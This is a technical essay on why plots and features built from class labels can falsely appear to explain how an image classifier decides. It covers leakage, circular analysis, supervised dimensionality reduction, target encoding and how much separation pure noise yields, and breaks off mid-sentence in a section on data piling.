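# Visualisations built from class labels as explanations of image classifiers

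## What a label-built picture is supposed to explain

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answer through a very long series of multiplications and additions on the pixel values, and nobody can read a reason directly from that arithmetic. Analysts therefore often explain a classifier by plotting some simpler quantity computed from each image and pointing out that the classes separate in the plot much as the classifier separates them. This match may show what the classifier relies on, but it may also result from how the analyst built the plot, especially if they used the correct class of each image to build it.

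### One hundred images and a plot

Suppose a data set has 100 greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. Each image is a list of 784 brightness values. Fifty images belong to class A, say threes, and fifty to class B, say eights. An image's label is the class the data set gives it. The analyst trains a classifier on these images by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. The trained classifier's decision is the class or score it outputs for an image. The decision can differ from the label, as when the classifier labels a badly written three as an eight. A held-out image is one used neither to train the classifier nor to build the plot, and the example has none so far.

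Next the analyst needs something to plot. An engineered feature is a quantity that a rule of the analyst's own choosing computes from an image, such as its average brightness or a measure of its texture. In this case the analyst averages the 50 A images pixel by pixel, does the same for the 50 B images, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a template of 784 numbers, positive where the A images tend to be brighter and negative where the B images do. The score of an image x is

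s(x) = Σⱼ xⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ),

where xⱼ is the brightness of pixel j in that image, and aⱼ and bⱼ are the average brightness of pixel j in the two classes. An image scores high if it is bright where A images are usually bright. Nobody could write down this rule without the labels, since the labels determine which images go into which average. That makes the score a label-built feature.

The analyst now plots the 100 scores as dots along a line and colours each dot by the classifier's decision. The A images cluster on the right and the B images on the left, and the colour changes at about the place where the two groups meet.

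### Dependence, difference and prediction

The caption under such a plot usually runs something like "the classifier tells A from B by this feature". That is a claim about dependence: if the feature had a different value, and everything else about the image stayed as it was, the classifier's output would change, at least for some images. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give a formal version. With f(x) for the classifier's output and M for the feature, the classifier uses M if

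P( f(x) | do(M = m₁) ) ≠ P( f(x) | do(M = m₂) )

for at least one pair of values m₁ and m₂. The "do" comes from the theory of causal inference and stands for setting M by hand, as opposed to picking out images in which M happens to have that value. The difference matters a good deal here. Images that happen to have a high score are mostly A images, and they differ from the rest in every other way in which A images differ from B images.

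Two weaker claims are easy to mistake for this one. The first is that the feature differs between the classes, meaning that the A images have a higher average score than the B images. The second is that the feature predicts the label, meaning that someone who knows only the score can guess the label well. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A large enough sample will establish the difference beyond reasonable doubt, but guessing the label with the best possible cut-off is correct only about 60% of the time.

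Neither weaker claim is about the classifier. The analyst could establish both from the images and labels alone, so evidence for them cannot establish dependence. Su and Zhang prove this with a simple example. Let an image carry two independent quantities, M and Z, and let the classifier output the sign of Z. Anyone can read M exactly from the image, but changing M never changes the output.

A classifier can also depend on a feature that doesn't predict the class of held-out images. For example, a classifier trained on only 100 images may respond to a speck in one corner that happened to appear mostly in the A images. Dependence is a relation between the feature and the classifier, not a stronger form of prediction, so evidence for it has to involve the classifier.

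Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have run into the same gap, as neuroscientists did before them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish information that is present in a system from information that its computation uses. One of their examples is human vision, where experimenters can recover the category of a viewed object from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. They advise removing or changing the information and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists the error among four basic ways in which explanations of networks fail. It uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch", meaning that the analyst measures one quantity and makes a claim about another.

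The dependence claim is hard to establish, as Su and Zhang's own work shows. They audited a benchmark in which a classifier has to recognise a drone's intent from video. They found several kinds of evidence that accuracy came from static cues and memory of particular flight programs, and no sign that it needed the drone's motion. They still graded their evidence on the classifier's behaviour as weak, because they had not run an experiment that altered the motion itself.

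The analyst's plot shows a little more than the two weaker claims, because its colours add the classifier's decisions. But the colours show only that score and decision go together across these 100 images, which can happen in several ways without dependence.

### Three ways the match can mislead

Suppose the analyst drops the scores and instead displays each image multiplied pixel by pixel by the average image of its own class, to bring out what is typical in it. The displayed images fall into two plainly different groups. However, a uniformly grey square treated the same way would look like an A if it were labelled A and like a B if it were labelled B. This is own-label leakage, meaning that the value or picture shown for an image depends on that image's own label.

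Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, found this mistake in attributions, which are scores for how much each pixel or other input influenced a decision. Many popular attribution methods require the analyst to name a class to explain. If the analyst names the true label, the method can give low scores to evidence against it, and a display of the top-scoring inputs then hides that evidence. In their example, a patient's chance of readmission might be 55% based on the full hospital note, but may appear to be 80% when the word "denies" is missing from "denies chest pain". They prove that inputs selected in this way can predict the label better than the complete set does, which inputs selected without reference to class cannot do on average. They therefore hold that the method should have no access to the true labels when it produces the explanation.

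The template score is less blatant, because once the template exists the analyst can score a new image without knowing its label. But if the analyst replaces the 100 images with random static, assigns 50 A labels and 50 B labels at random, and then averages, subtracts and plots as before, the dots still separate by label. This happens because each image makes up a fiftieth of the average it is compared with, and the small coincidences add up over 784 pixels. The colours may well match the labels too, since deep networks can fit random labels perfectly, as Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) note in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. Construction separation is class contrast that the building procedure produces even when images and labels are unrelated.

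Statisticians call the general error behind it circular analysis, or "double dipping", which means using the same data first to decide what to look at and then to judge what is there. The standard demonstration comes from brain imaging. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues took scans of people who viewed pictures of objects while performing one of two judgment tasks. They used all the data to pick out the voxels (the small cells of volume that make up a scan) whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the data into a training half and a test half and tried to decode, from the activity pattern, which task the person was doing and what category of object was on view. Accuracy was above 90% for both, against a chance level of 50%, and it was also above 90% when they ran the same analysis on randomly generated numbers.

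When they chose the voxels using data separate from the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, task decoding also fell to chance, but category decoding held at about 75%. The circular analysis had made the two original findings look equally good, although the category result was real but inflated and the task result was spurious.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed the 134 functional magnetic resonance imaging studies that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one analysis of this kind in 42% of them. They did not conclude that the main claims of all those studies were wrong, since a paper's argument may not rest on the distorted result and the distortion may be small. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call selective analysis perfectly justifiable if the result would be independent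 of the selection criterion if there were no real effect. The simplest way to ensure this is to select on one part of the data and test on another.

Data leakage is a closely related problem in machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. One of their eight types of leakage is choosing features on training and test data together. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by May 2024 the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts concern inflated accuracy figures and not explanatory pictures, so they are little help in estimating how often label-built plots go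 wrong, but they do suggest that competent people routinely make this sort of mistake.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept such as "horse" from the internal values of a larger network. They fitted each probe to 50 images with the concept and 50 without, almost exactly the scale of the running example. For all 148 concepts, the probe perfectly separated the images used for fitting, but average accuracy on new images was 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so most of the probes had found something, but a plot of the fitting images would have shown perfect separation for every probe, including the bad ones.

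A feature can predict the class of held-out images and still play no part in the classifier's decision. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to classify images of single bars as horizontal or vertical. In these images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they flipped the colour of each test bar and changed nothing else, the network's predictions stayed the same, so it had learned orientation and nothing about colour. Yet TCAV, a widely used method that scores how much a human-chosen concept matters to a class, gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and class probably caused this error.

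A plot of redness against the network's decisions would have fooled a person in the same way, with about nine dots in ten on the expected side. This is a shared-label match, in which the feature and the decisions agree only because both track the label. (The images in the running example are grey, but brightness could replace redness.) Avoiding labels doesn't prevent such a match, since an analyst could define redness without looking at any. Using labels raises the risk, because an analyst who searches for whatever separates the classes will find every feature that tracks the label, whether or not the network uses it.

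Each of these failures needs its own test, because a picture can pass the test for one and fail the test for another. To detect own-label leakage, the analyst can change the label of a single image and see whether its picture changes. Held-out images don't help if the rule uses their labels too; the grey square was new and still came out as an A. To detect construction separation, the analyst can randomly reassign the labels and repeat the whole procedure, or score held-out images with the old template. The red and green bars would pass both checks, because the link between colour and class in that data set is real. To detect a shared-label match, the analyst can use an image on which label and decision disagree or, better, change the feature directly, as with the flipped colour.

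### Why labels are a reasonable place to look

Analysts have good reason to use class labels when choosing features, because the classifier was trained on the same labels. Training reinforced whatever helped to reproduce those labels, so a feature that separates the labelled classes is a far better candidate for what the classifier uses than a feature picked without regard to class.

There is some direct evidence for this. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), image networks learned to classify by one feature, such as shape, while other features varied independently of the label. Training made the feature that determined the label easier to read from the network's internal values, unless it was already as easy to read as it could be. The irrelevant features became harder to read, though accuracy stayed above chance. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*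 (2025) gives some support for using class averages in particular. It describes neural collapse, in which the values in a network's last internal layer cluster tightly around one average per class near the end of training. However, these are averages of internal values, while the analyst's template consists of averages of pixels.

The evidence closest to the template comes from Belrose and colleagues, who edited images of one class so that each pixel's range of values matched that of another class. A Pekinese dog given the pixel statistics of goldfish keeps its shape and only gains a reddish tint. Early in training, roughly between steps 16 and 4,096, the networks classified these images as the other class, most consistently around step 512. The effect faded as the networks later relied on more complex statistics. Because Belrose and colleagues changed the images and observed the output,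 their results are evidence that the classifications depended on the pixel statistics rather than just matching them.

So the analyst's template might describe a classifier well early in training and poorly a few thousand steps later. The plot would hardly change, because the positions of the dots depend only on the images and labels, and the colours will be nearly the same as long as both versions of the classifier get most of the 100 images right.

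## Tracing where the labels enter the picture

To check a plot built from class labels, the analyst first lists every step between the raw images and the finished plot. For each step, the analyst notes whether it used labels, whose labels it used, and whether they included the label of the displayed image. This check requires no new images or access to the classifier, and its results determine which further tests the plot needs.

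Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, recommends a similar audit for accuracy figures, which asks what information from the test data can reach the model and how directly. Many researchers ask only whether they prepared the data before or after setting the test data aside, which Sharma considers too coarse. Sharma also measured how much various mistakes raise a classifier's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Over eight data sets, choosing features with the help of the test labels raised AUC by 1.93 percentage points on average. Using the test data's values without their labels, to rescale the features or fill in missing entries, changed it by about a tenth of a point or less. These were tables of numbers and fairly simple classifiers, and Sharma warns that label-free steps can distort results in other settings,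 but it still makes sense to look for the labels first.

### The template, step by step

For the template plot, picking 50 images of each class uses the labels only for counting. Averaging uses all 100 labels, including the label of every image that later appears as a dot. Subtracting and scoring depend on the labels only through these averages. The colours come from a classifier that the analyst trained on the same labels.

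Since each image makes up a fiftieth of its own class's average, the score of an image labelled A contains the term

Σⱼ xⱼ² / 50.

If the image were labelled B, it would belong to the other average and the same term would be subtracted. The rest of the score comes from the other 99 images. A held-out image is in neither average, so its score has no such term.

Labels can also enter in less obvious ways. If the analyst measures texture with a network that somebody else trained to recognise digits, labels entered when that network was trained. If the analyst averages the images by the classifier's decisions instead of the labels, the decisions play the role of labels, and a plot coloured by decision will separate partly because the decisions were used to make it. The groups can even come from the images themselves. *ClusterDE*, a paper on gene activity in single cells, describes a case where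 researchers use an algorithm to split one uniform type of cell into two clusters and then look for genes that differ between them. Some genes are bound to differ, because the algorithm used their values to make the split.

### LDA and PLS-DA

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also gives each pixel a weight and adds up the weighted brightness values. It chooses the weights to maximise the ratio of between-class variance to within-class variance, as *Raman Spectroscopy and Machine Learning for Agricultural Applications* explains. For two classes this means maximising

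J(w) = (w·(a − b))² / (wᵀSw),

where w is the list of weights, a and b are the two average images, and S is a 784 by 784 table of how the pixels vary together among images of the same class. The solution is proportional to S⁻¹(a − b). This is the analyst's template with a correction for pixels that vary a lot within a class or largely duplicate one another. Labels enter twice, since the averages and S both require images sorted by class. With only 100 images S has no inverse, so the analyst has to reduce the number of pixels first or stabilise S in some way, and that step needs its own line in the audit.

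Partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) is popular in chemometrics, the statistics of chemical measurements. Ruiz-Perez, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *So you think you can PLS-DA?*, compare it with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that ignores labels. Let X be the table of pixel values with one image per row, and y the list of labels written as +1 and −1. Among weights of a fixed overall length,

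PCA maximises var(Xw), and PLS-DA maximises cov(Xw, y).

The covariance is largest when w is proportional to Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ, where xᵢ is the i-th image and x̄ is the average of all images. For two classes, this sum is a multiple of a − b, so the first PLS-DA component is the same as the analyst's template unless the software rescales the pixels beforehand. PLS-DA computes each later component from what remains after the earlier ones are removed, using the labels again each time.

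PLS-DA will also separate randomly labelled points if there are enough features, and Ruiz-Perez and colleagues advise cross-validation even when the method is used only to make a plot. Using labels also doesn't guarantee that the method finds the features that determine the class. In one of their simulations, the class depended on whether the sum of ten features passed a threshold, and PCA picked out those ten features better than a version of PLS-DA did. The setup helped PCA, because only those ten features were correlated with each other. When the classes formed two clusters, PLS-DA was clearly better.

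Sliced inverse regression is one of the methods that Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026) review in *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*. It standardises the data, averages it within slices of the label, and looks for the directions in which those averages differ most. If the slices are two classes, it finds the same direction as LDA.

### Supervised UMAP

UMAP is a widely used method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map. It links each image i to its nearest neighbours by pixel distance and gives the link to neighbour j the weight

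wᵢⱼ = exp(−max(0, dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two images, ρᵢ is the distance from i to its closest neighbour, and σᵢ sets how quickly the weight falls off. UMAP then arranges the points in the plane so that strongly linked images end up close together. None of this uses labels.

The supervised version changes only the weights. According to Zhang and colleagues, it multiplies the weight of a link between two images with different labels by e^(−f), where f = 2.5/(1 − α) and α is a setting between 0 and 1. α defaults to 0.5, according to the *UMAP API Guide*, the manual for the standard Python package, umap-learn. At that setting f is 5, so a link between a three and an eight keeps less than 1% of its weight, however similar the two images are. Changing an image's label weakens its links to its old class and restores its links to the new one, which is a direct form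 of own-label leakage.

In umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_*, however, the next step rescales each image's links so that the strongest has weight 1. An image with no neighbours of its own class therefore stays linked to the neighbours it has, and can end up as a stray dot in the wrong group.

*UMAP for Supervised Dimension Reduction and Metric Learning*, a tutorial for the umap-learn package, uses Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 pictures of clothing in the same 28 by 28 format as MNIST. Coats, shirts and pullovers overlap heavily when UMAP runs without labels, but the classes separate cleanly when it is given them. The tutorial calls this "expected – we gave the algorithm all the class information". It then fits the map on the labelled training images and adds the test images without their labels. Most land in the right group, but some T-shirts mix with shirts and some pullovers with coats.

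uwot's *Metric Learning with UMAP*, the documentation of a version for the R language, puts numbers on a similar exercise. Guessing the class of a test image from the nearest training image was correct 71% of the time on the ordinary map and 83% on the supervised one. On the raw pixels, with no map at all, it was correct 85% of the time. The labels helped UMAP to keep class information that it would otherwise have lost in squeezing 784 dimensions into two, but the map contained no more of it than the pixels did.

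A visualisation may have been built with class labels even if its caption names a label-free method. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (Minch, 2023) presents a procedure that turns any such method into a supervised one. It is safer to look in the code for where the analyst passes in the labels.

### Choosing features first and plotting them afterwards

Labels are easiest to miss when they only decide what goes into the plot. Suppose the analyst ranks the 784 pixels by

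tⱼ = (aⱼ − bⱼ) / √((uⱼ² + vⱼ²)/50),

where uⱼ and vⱼ are the standard deviations of pixel j in the two classes. The analyst keeps the 30 pixels with the largest values, positive or negative, and draws them as a heatmap with one row per image, or gives them to a clustering algorithm. The clustering uses no labels, so the methods section can truthfully describe it as unsupervised. But every pixel it receives is there because it differed between the classes.

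*Correspondence regarding "Effect of active smoking on the human bronchial epithelium transcriptome"*, a letter about a study of smokers' airways, objects to a figure made in this way. The researchers had selected 609 markers of gene activity that differed between current smokers and people who had never smoked, then clustered the samples on those markers. According to the letter, the distinct clusters were to be expected and mean nothing. The researchers had also added former smokers, whose data played no part in the selection, and treated the pattern across all three groups as meaningful. But random data for three groups would be expected to give a similar pattern, according to the letter. This makes sense, because the selection separates two of the groups and leaves the third in between.

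The audit therefore has to cover features that the analyst tried and dropped. If an analyst computes 500 texture measures and shows only the two that best separate the classes, the analyst has used the labels to choose them, even if neither measure's formula includes class.

### Target encoding

Some features are categories and not numbers. Suppose the data set records who wrote each digit, and the analyst wants to place writers along an axis. Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of its members, counting A as 1 and B as 0. A writer with eight threes and two eights gets 0.8. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017), in *CatBoost*, a paper on a popular machine-learning package, give the usual formula for image k:

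vₖ = (sum of labels in k's category + c·p) / (number of images in k's category + c).

Here p is a default value, often the average label in the whole data set, and c sets how strongly small categories are pulled towards p.

With c = 0, a writer who contributed a single image gets that image's own label, 1 or 0. Pulling the value towards the default doesn't help, because with c = 1 and p = 0.5, a lone A gets 0.75 and a lone B gets 0.25, and any cut-off between them still sorts the images perfectly. Prokhorenkova and colleagues point out that if every category is unique and unrelated to the label, a model trained on such values will be right on every training example but only half of the new ones.

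The problem is smaller in larger categories, since an image's own label has a share of about 1/n in a category of n images. Sharma measured this by adding a categorical column of pure noise to each data set and encoding it with all the labels, including those of the test data. AUC rose by 5.87 points with about two rows per category, 1.24 with ten, and 0.61 with fifty. On real categories, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found an average rise of 0.021, or about two points, over 1,208 data sets when the encoding used the test labels. Replacing categories with arbitrary whole numbers, which requires no labels, had almost no effect.

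Averaging only the other images' labels, the obvious remedy, can make things worse. If a writer has five threes and five eights, then for each three, the other nine images include four threes, so its value is 4/9. For each eight, the other nine include five threes, so its value is 5/9. A plot of these values puts all the threes in one column and all the eights in another, even though the ten images have the same writer and knowing the writer therefore can't help distinguish them. A new image by this writer would get 5/10, a value that none of the ten has.

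Changing one image's label does not expose the problem. If a three is relabelled as an eight, the other nine images still include four threes, so the relabelled image's value stays at 4/9. Strictly speaking, this is construction separation rather than own-label leakage. The values reveal the labels because the total is fixed and each image's value is what remains after subtracting its label.

A common compromise is to divide the images into several parts, or folds, and encode each fold with averages from the rest. *TabPrep* (2026) uses this method so that no training row's own label enters its code. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the ten images form five pairs, a pair of threes gets 3/8, a mixed pair gets 4/8 and a pair of eights gets 5/8, so the code still reveals an image's label unless its pair is mixed.

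If a writer appears in only one fold, the analyst needs a default value. *TabDAG* (2026) warns that the average over all images includes the label of the image being encoded, and advises taking the default from the other folds instead. The overall average does include that label, but it gives every such image the same default, which cannot separate the classes by itself. With 50 images of each class and folds of one image, a default from the other folds would be 49/99 for each A and 50/99 for each B. This is the leave-one-out problem again, because the default excludes the image's own label but still differs by class.

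Prokhorenkova and colleagues fix this with ordered target statistics, which put the images in a random order and encode each one using only the earlier images in its category. The encoding of a new image can use all the images in its category. Suppose the writer's ten images come up in the order 3, 3, 3, 8, 8, 3, 8, 8, 3, 8, with c = 1 and p = 0.5. The threes get 0.50, 0.75, 0.83, 0.58 and 0.50, and the eights get 0.88, 0.70, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.55. No cut-off separates the two groups.

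The repair works by scattering the values. In a category this small and exactly balanced, threes still tend to score a little lower than eights, because each three has one fewer three among the other images. The scatter hides this tendency, which fades as categories grow. Averaging the values over many random orders would reduce the scatter but bring the original problem back, because the average over all possible orders is the same for every three by this writer and differs from the value shared by every eight.

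A simpler method for a plot is to compute the averages on half of the images and display only the other half. Prokhorenkova and colleagues reject this for training because it wastes data, but an analyst who needs only a few hundred dots usually has enough images to do this.

### Images made from tables

Researchers sometimes turn each row of a table into an image so that they can classify it with a network designed for pictures. The class labels may have influenced how these images were made, and the only way to find out is to read the method's description.

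They clearly do in the Dynamic Weighted Tabular Method (DWTM), which Iqbal, Mukta and Hasan (2022) introduce in *A Dynamic Weighted Tabular Method for Convolutional Neural Networks*. DWTM prints each value in a row as text and gives more space to columns that are more strongly associated with the class. If rᵢ is the strength of association for column i, its share of an image of m by n pixels is

areaᵢ = m·n·rᵢ / Σr.

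In the example, the image is 128 by 128 pixels and three columns have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first column gets 8,192 pixels, in a box 128 wide and 64 high, and the other two get about 4,915 and 3,277. Given the lengths of text, the three boxes are slightly too tall for the canvas, so the method would shrink the type in the last one. In a wide table, the columns least related to the class can disappear entirely.

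All the images share one layout, so the sizes of the boxes cannot separate the classes. The biggest box reflects a correlation with the label that existed before any training, so its size doesn't show that it matters most to the classifier. Iqbal and colleagues describe creating the images before splitting them into training and test sets, which suggests that the test labels also helped to set the layout.

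*LM-IGTD* (Gómez-Martínez, Lara-Abelenda and colleagues, 2024) reviews many other methods of this kind. EDLT, for example, orders the columns partly by their correlation with the label. DeepInsight, REFINED and IGTD place columns by their similarity to one another, without using the labels. HACNet learns its layout together with the classifier, so the labels affect the layout through training.

Their own method makes small tables into larger images by adding slightly altered copies of the columns. One variant adds about the same number of copies for every column. The other adds more copies of columns that label-based rankings rate as relevant. This matters for explanation because Gómez-Martínez and colleagues go on to draw heatmaps of where the network focuses, which on hepatitis data highlight the pixels for steroid use, clotting time and bilirubin. On images from the second variant, a column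 can light up a large area partly because the labels gave it more pixels. (Heatmaps and masks computed for a chosen class raise a further problem, which has its own section below.)

### Colour, and choosing among plots

Colouring the points of an ordinary PCA or UMAP map by class doesn't move them, so the colouring creates no separation in their positions. It does influence what people see, however. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain that viewers automatically treat nearby points as similar and points in separate regions as distinct, and that a misleading visual impression is hard to overcome. Two colours can make a single cloud with a slight left-to-right drift look like two groups. The remedy is to print the plot in one colour as well and check whether anyone would draw a boundary there.

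A more serious problem arises if the analyst makes several maps with different settings and keeps the one in which the colours separate best. The labels then determine which plot is kept, much as they determined the pixels for the heatmap, even though they weren't used to compute any of the maps. The audit should therefore record how many versions the analyst made and how the published one was chosen.

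### What each construction needs

The tests in the table look for own-label leakage and construction separation. They cannot rule out a shared-label match.

| Construction | Where labels enter | Own-label leakage? | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image multiplied by its own class's average | When displaying the image | Yes, even for new images | Change one image's label and redraw |
| Difference of class averages | Averaging | Yes for images in the averages; no for held-out images | Shuffle labels and rebuild; score held-out images |
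| LDA and PLS-DA | Fitting the pixel weights | Yes for images used in fitting; no for held-out images | Shuffle labels and refit; project held-out images |
| Supervised UMAP | Weakening links between classes | Yes for images supplied with labels; no for images added without them | Add held-out images without their labels |
| Ranking features, then a heatmap or clustering | Choosing the features | Yes for images used in the ranking, usually weakly | Shuffle labels and repeat the ranking; draw held-out images |
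| Target encoding, plain | Averaging labels within a category | Yes, most strongly in small categories | Change one label; encode held-out images |
| Target encoding without the image's own label | Averaging the other labels | No, but the value can still reveal the label | Shuffle labels or encode held-out images; changing one label will not reveal it |
| Ordered target statistics | Averaging earlier labels | No, if the default value is fixed in advance | Shuffle labels; don't average over orders |
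| DWTM, EDLT and label-ranked copies in LM-IGTD | Setting size, place or number of pixels | Slight, for images whose labels helped to set the layout | Set the layout on training images only; shuffle labels and rebuild |
| DeepInsight, REFINED and IGTD | Not in the layout | No | Check other steps, such as choosing the columns |
| Colouring dots by class | Colour only | Not in the positions | View in one colour; count the versions tried |

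## How much class contrast pure noise produces

The analyst can calculate in advance how far the template will separate two classes of random noise, using only the number of pixels and the number of images. With 784 pixels and 50 images per class, it separates them almost completely.

### The template on static

Suppose each image consists of d pixels, each an independent random number with average 0 and variance 1. The analyst randomly labels n images A and another n images B. The average of one pixel over n images has a variance of 1/n, so the difference between its two class averages, aⱼ − bⱼ, has a variance of 2/n. This difference is small but almost never zero, and the squares add up over the pixels:

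Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ)² ≈ 2d/n.

The template, seen as an arrow in d-dimensional space, therefore has a length of about √(2d/n). Let the analyst now shrink or stretch it to length 1 and score the images again. The average A score minus the average B score equals the original length of the template, an identity that Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, use in their analysis of such projections. Within each class, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1, the same as a single pixel. So

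gap between the classes ≈ √(2d/n) standard deviations.

For d = 784 and n = 50, this is √31.36, or 5.6. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would put about 0.3% of the images on the wrong side. It would sort all 100 images correctly in roughly three out of four sets of static.

The whole gap comes from the term Σⱼ xⱼ²/50 that each image contributes to its own score. On static this term is about 784/50, or 15.7, so the classes are 31.4 apart on the original scale. The standard deviation on that scale is 5.6, so the gap is 5.6 standard deviations.

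Fresh images have no such term, so the expected gap between classes is zero. With fifty fresh images per class, chance will still produce a small difference, typically about 0.2 standard deviations, which is as likely to be in the wrong direction as the right one.

The table gives the gap between the classes, in standard deviations, for the images used to make the template. A cut-off halfway between the classes misclassifies about 31% of the images at a gap of 1, 16% at a gap of 2, and 2% at a gap of 4.

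| Independent noise features (d) | 10 images per class | 50 per class | 500 per class | 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 784 (28 by 28 pixels) | 12.5 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 45 | 20 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 150,528 (224 by 224 pixels, three colours) | 174 | 78 | 25 | 7.8 |

Only the ratio of pixels (d) to images (n) matters, so increasing both tenfold changes nothing. A data set with many images may therefore offer little protection against contrast produced by noise if each image also has many pixels.

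Other ways of choosing the pixel weights behave similarly. Wei and colleagues drew two groups of 50 samples from the same distribution of 1,000 independent variables and projected them with distance-weighted discrimination, a linear classifier designed for data with many features. The two groups were very well separated. For the plain template, the formula gives a gap of 6.3 with the same numbers of samples and variables.

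### Correlated pixels

Neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to be bright or dark together, and the corners of a digit image are nearly always black. This reduces the gap, because the chance differences accumulate over fewer than 784 independent quantities.

The same derivation works if d is replaced by an effective number of pixels. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the images, within a class, along their principal components. Then

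effective d = (Σₖ λₖ)² / Σₖ λₖ².

If all pixels are independent and equally variable, this gives d. If the static instead consists of two-by-two blocks of identical pixels, the image still has 784 pixels, but the effective d is 196, and the gap for 50 images per class falls from 5.6 to 2.8. If the images varied in only 30 independent and equally strong ways, the gap would be 1.1, and the two groups of scores would overlap heavily.

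Pure static thus exaggerates what the template can do with real images. To find the gap for a particular data set, an analyst can keep the real images and randomise only the labels. The reduction also depends on the method. The template gives the most weight to the patterns in which images vary most, so faint patterns hardly count. LDA's correction restores the weight of the faint patterns, so the number of independent patterns matters much more than their strength.

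### A flat boundary for every labelling

The template is one of infinitely many choices of pixel weights. A method that searches all of them can do better on noise, and a counting result shows how much better.

Three points on a sheet of paper, not all on one line, can be labelled with two classes in 2³ = 8 ways. A straight line can produce all eight, including the two in which all points fall on the same side. Four points have 16 labellings, and a line can produce at most 14. If the points form a square, no line can separate two opposite corners from the other two.

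Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the general count, though he credits the core of one proof to the much earlier mathematician Schläfli. Let N be the total number of images, so that N = 2n when the classes are equal in size. A flat boundary is the set of points at which some weighted sum of the d pixels equals a cut-off. The number of labellings that flat boundaries can produce is

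L(N, d) = 2 · [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d) ],

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k objects out of N − 1. For N = 4 and d = 2 this is 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14.

The proof adds one point at a time. For each labelling of N points that a boundary can produce, a boundary can also give a new point at least one of the two labels. Both labels are possible exactly when a boundary that produces the labelling can pass through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point reduces the dimension by one, so L(N, d−1) of the labellings allow both labels. Hence L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

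When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every possible k and equals 2ᴺ, the number of all labellings. The running example has 100 images and 784 pixels, so a flat boundary exists for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) ways to label the images, including the true one. The existence of a weighted sum of pixels that separates the threes from the eights is therefore no evidence that threes and eights differ.

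Separation remains likely well past this threshold. Cover shows that a flat boundary can separate exactly half of all possible labellings when there are two images for each adjustable number, which is 1,570 images for 784 weights and a cut-off. The chance that a random labelling is separable drops sharply around this point, from almost certain at 1,400 images to below one in a thousand at 1,700.

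Curved boundaries can produce many more labellings. Cover extends the count to them by treating products of pixels as additional features. A boundary that uses all squares and pairwise products of 784 pixels has 308,505 adjustable numbers, so it could produce half of all labellings of about 617,000 images, far more than the 70,000 in Fashion-MNIST.

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to d + 1 points on one flat boundary. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, because common kinds of random data satisfy it with probability 1. But Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) argue in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the condition usually fails for real data that concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, as images tend to. If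 it fails, the count can only be lower, because the sum above is an upper limit for any set of points (*Brains and pseudorandom generators*, 2013).

According to Häberle and Bölcskei, the number of dimensions that the data span takes the place of d. If 184 of the 784 pixels were black in every image, the images would span at most 600 dimensions, and the halfway point would drop from 1,570 images to about 1,200. The span can be much larger than the number of ways in which the images vary. Moving a digit sideways is a single kind of change, but it lights up different pixels at each step, so the resulting images span many dimensions. The low-dimensional structure of images therefore gives less protection than one might expect. In the running example it probably gives none, because 100 different handwritten digits are very unlikely to include one that is an exact weighted combination of the others.

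### Data piling

With enough pixels, the classes can do more than fall on opposite sides of a boundary. All the A images can receive one identical score and all the B images another. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, call this complete data piling and define it as a list of weights w for which

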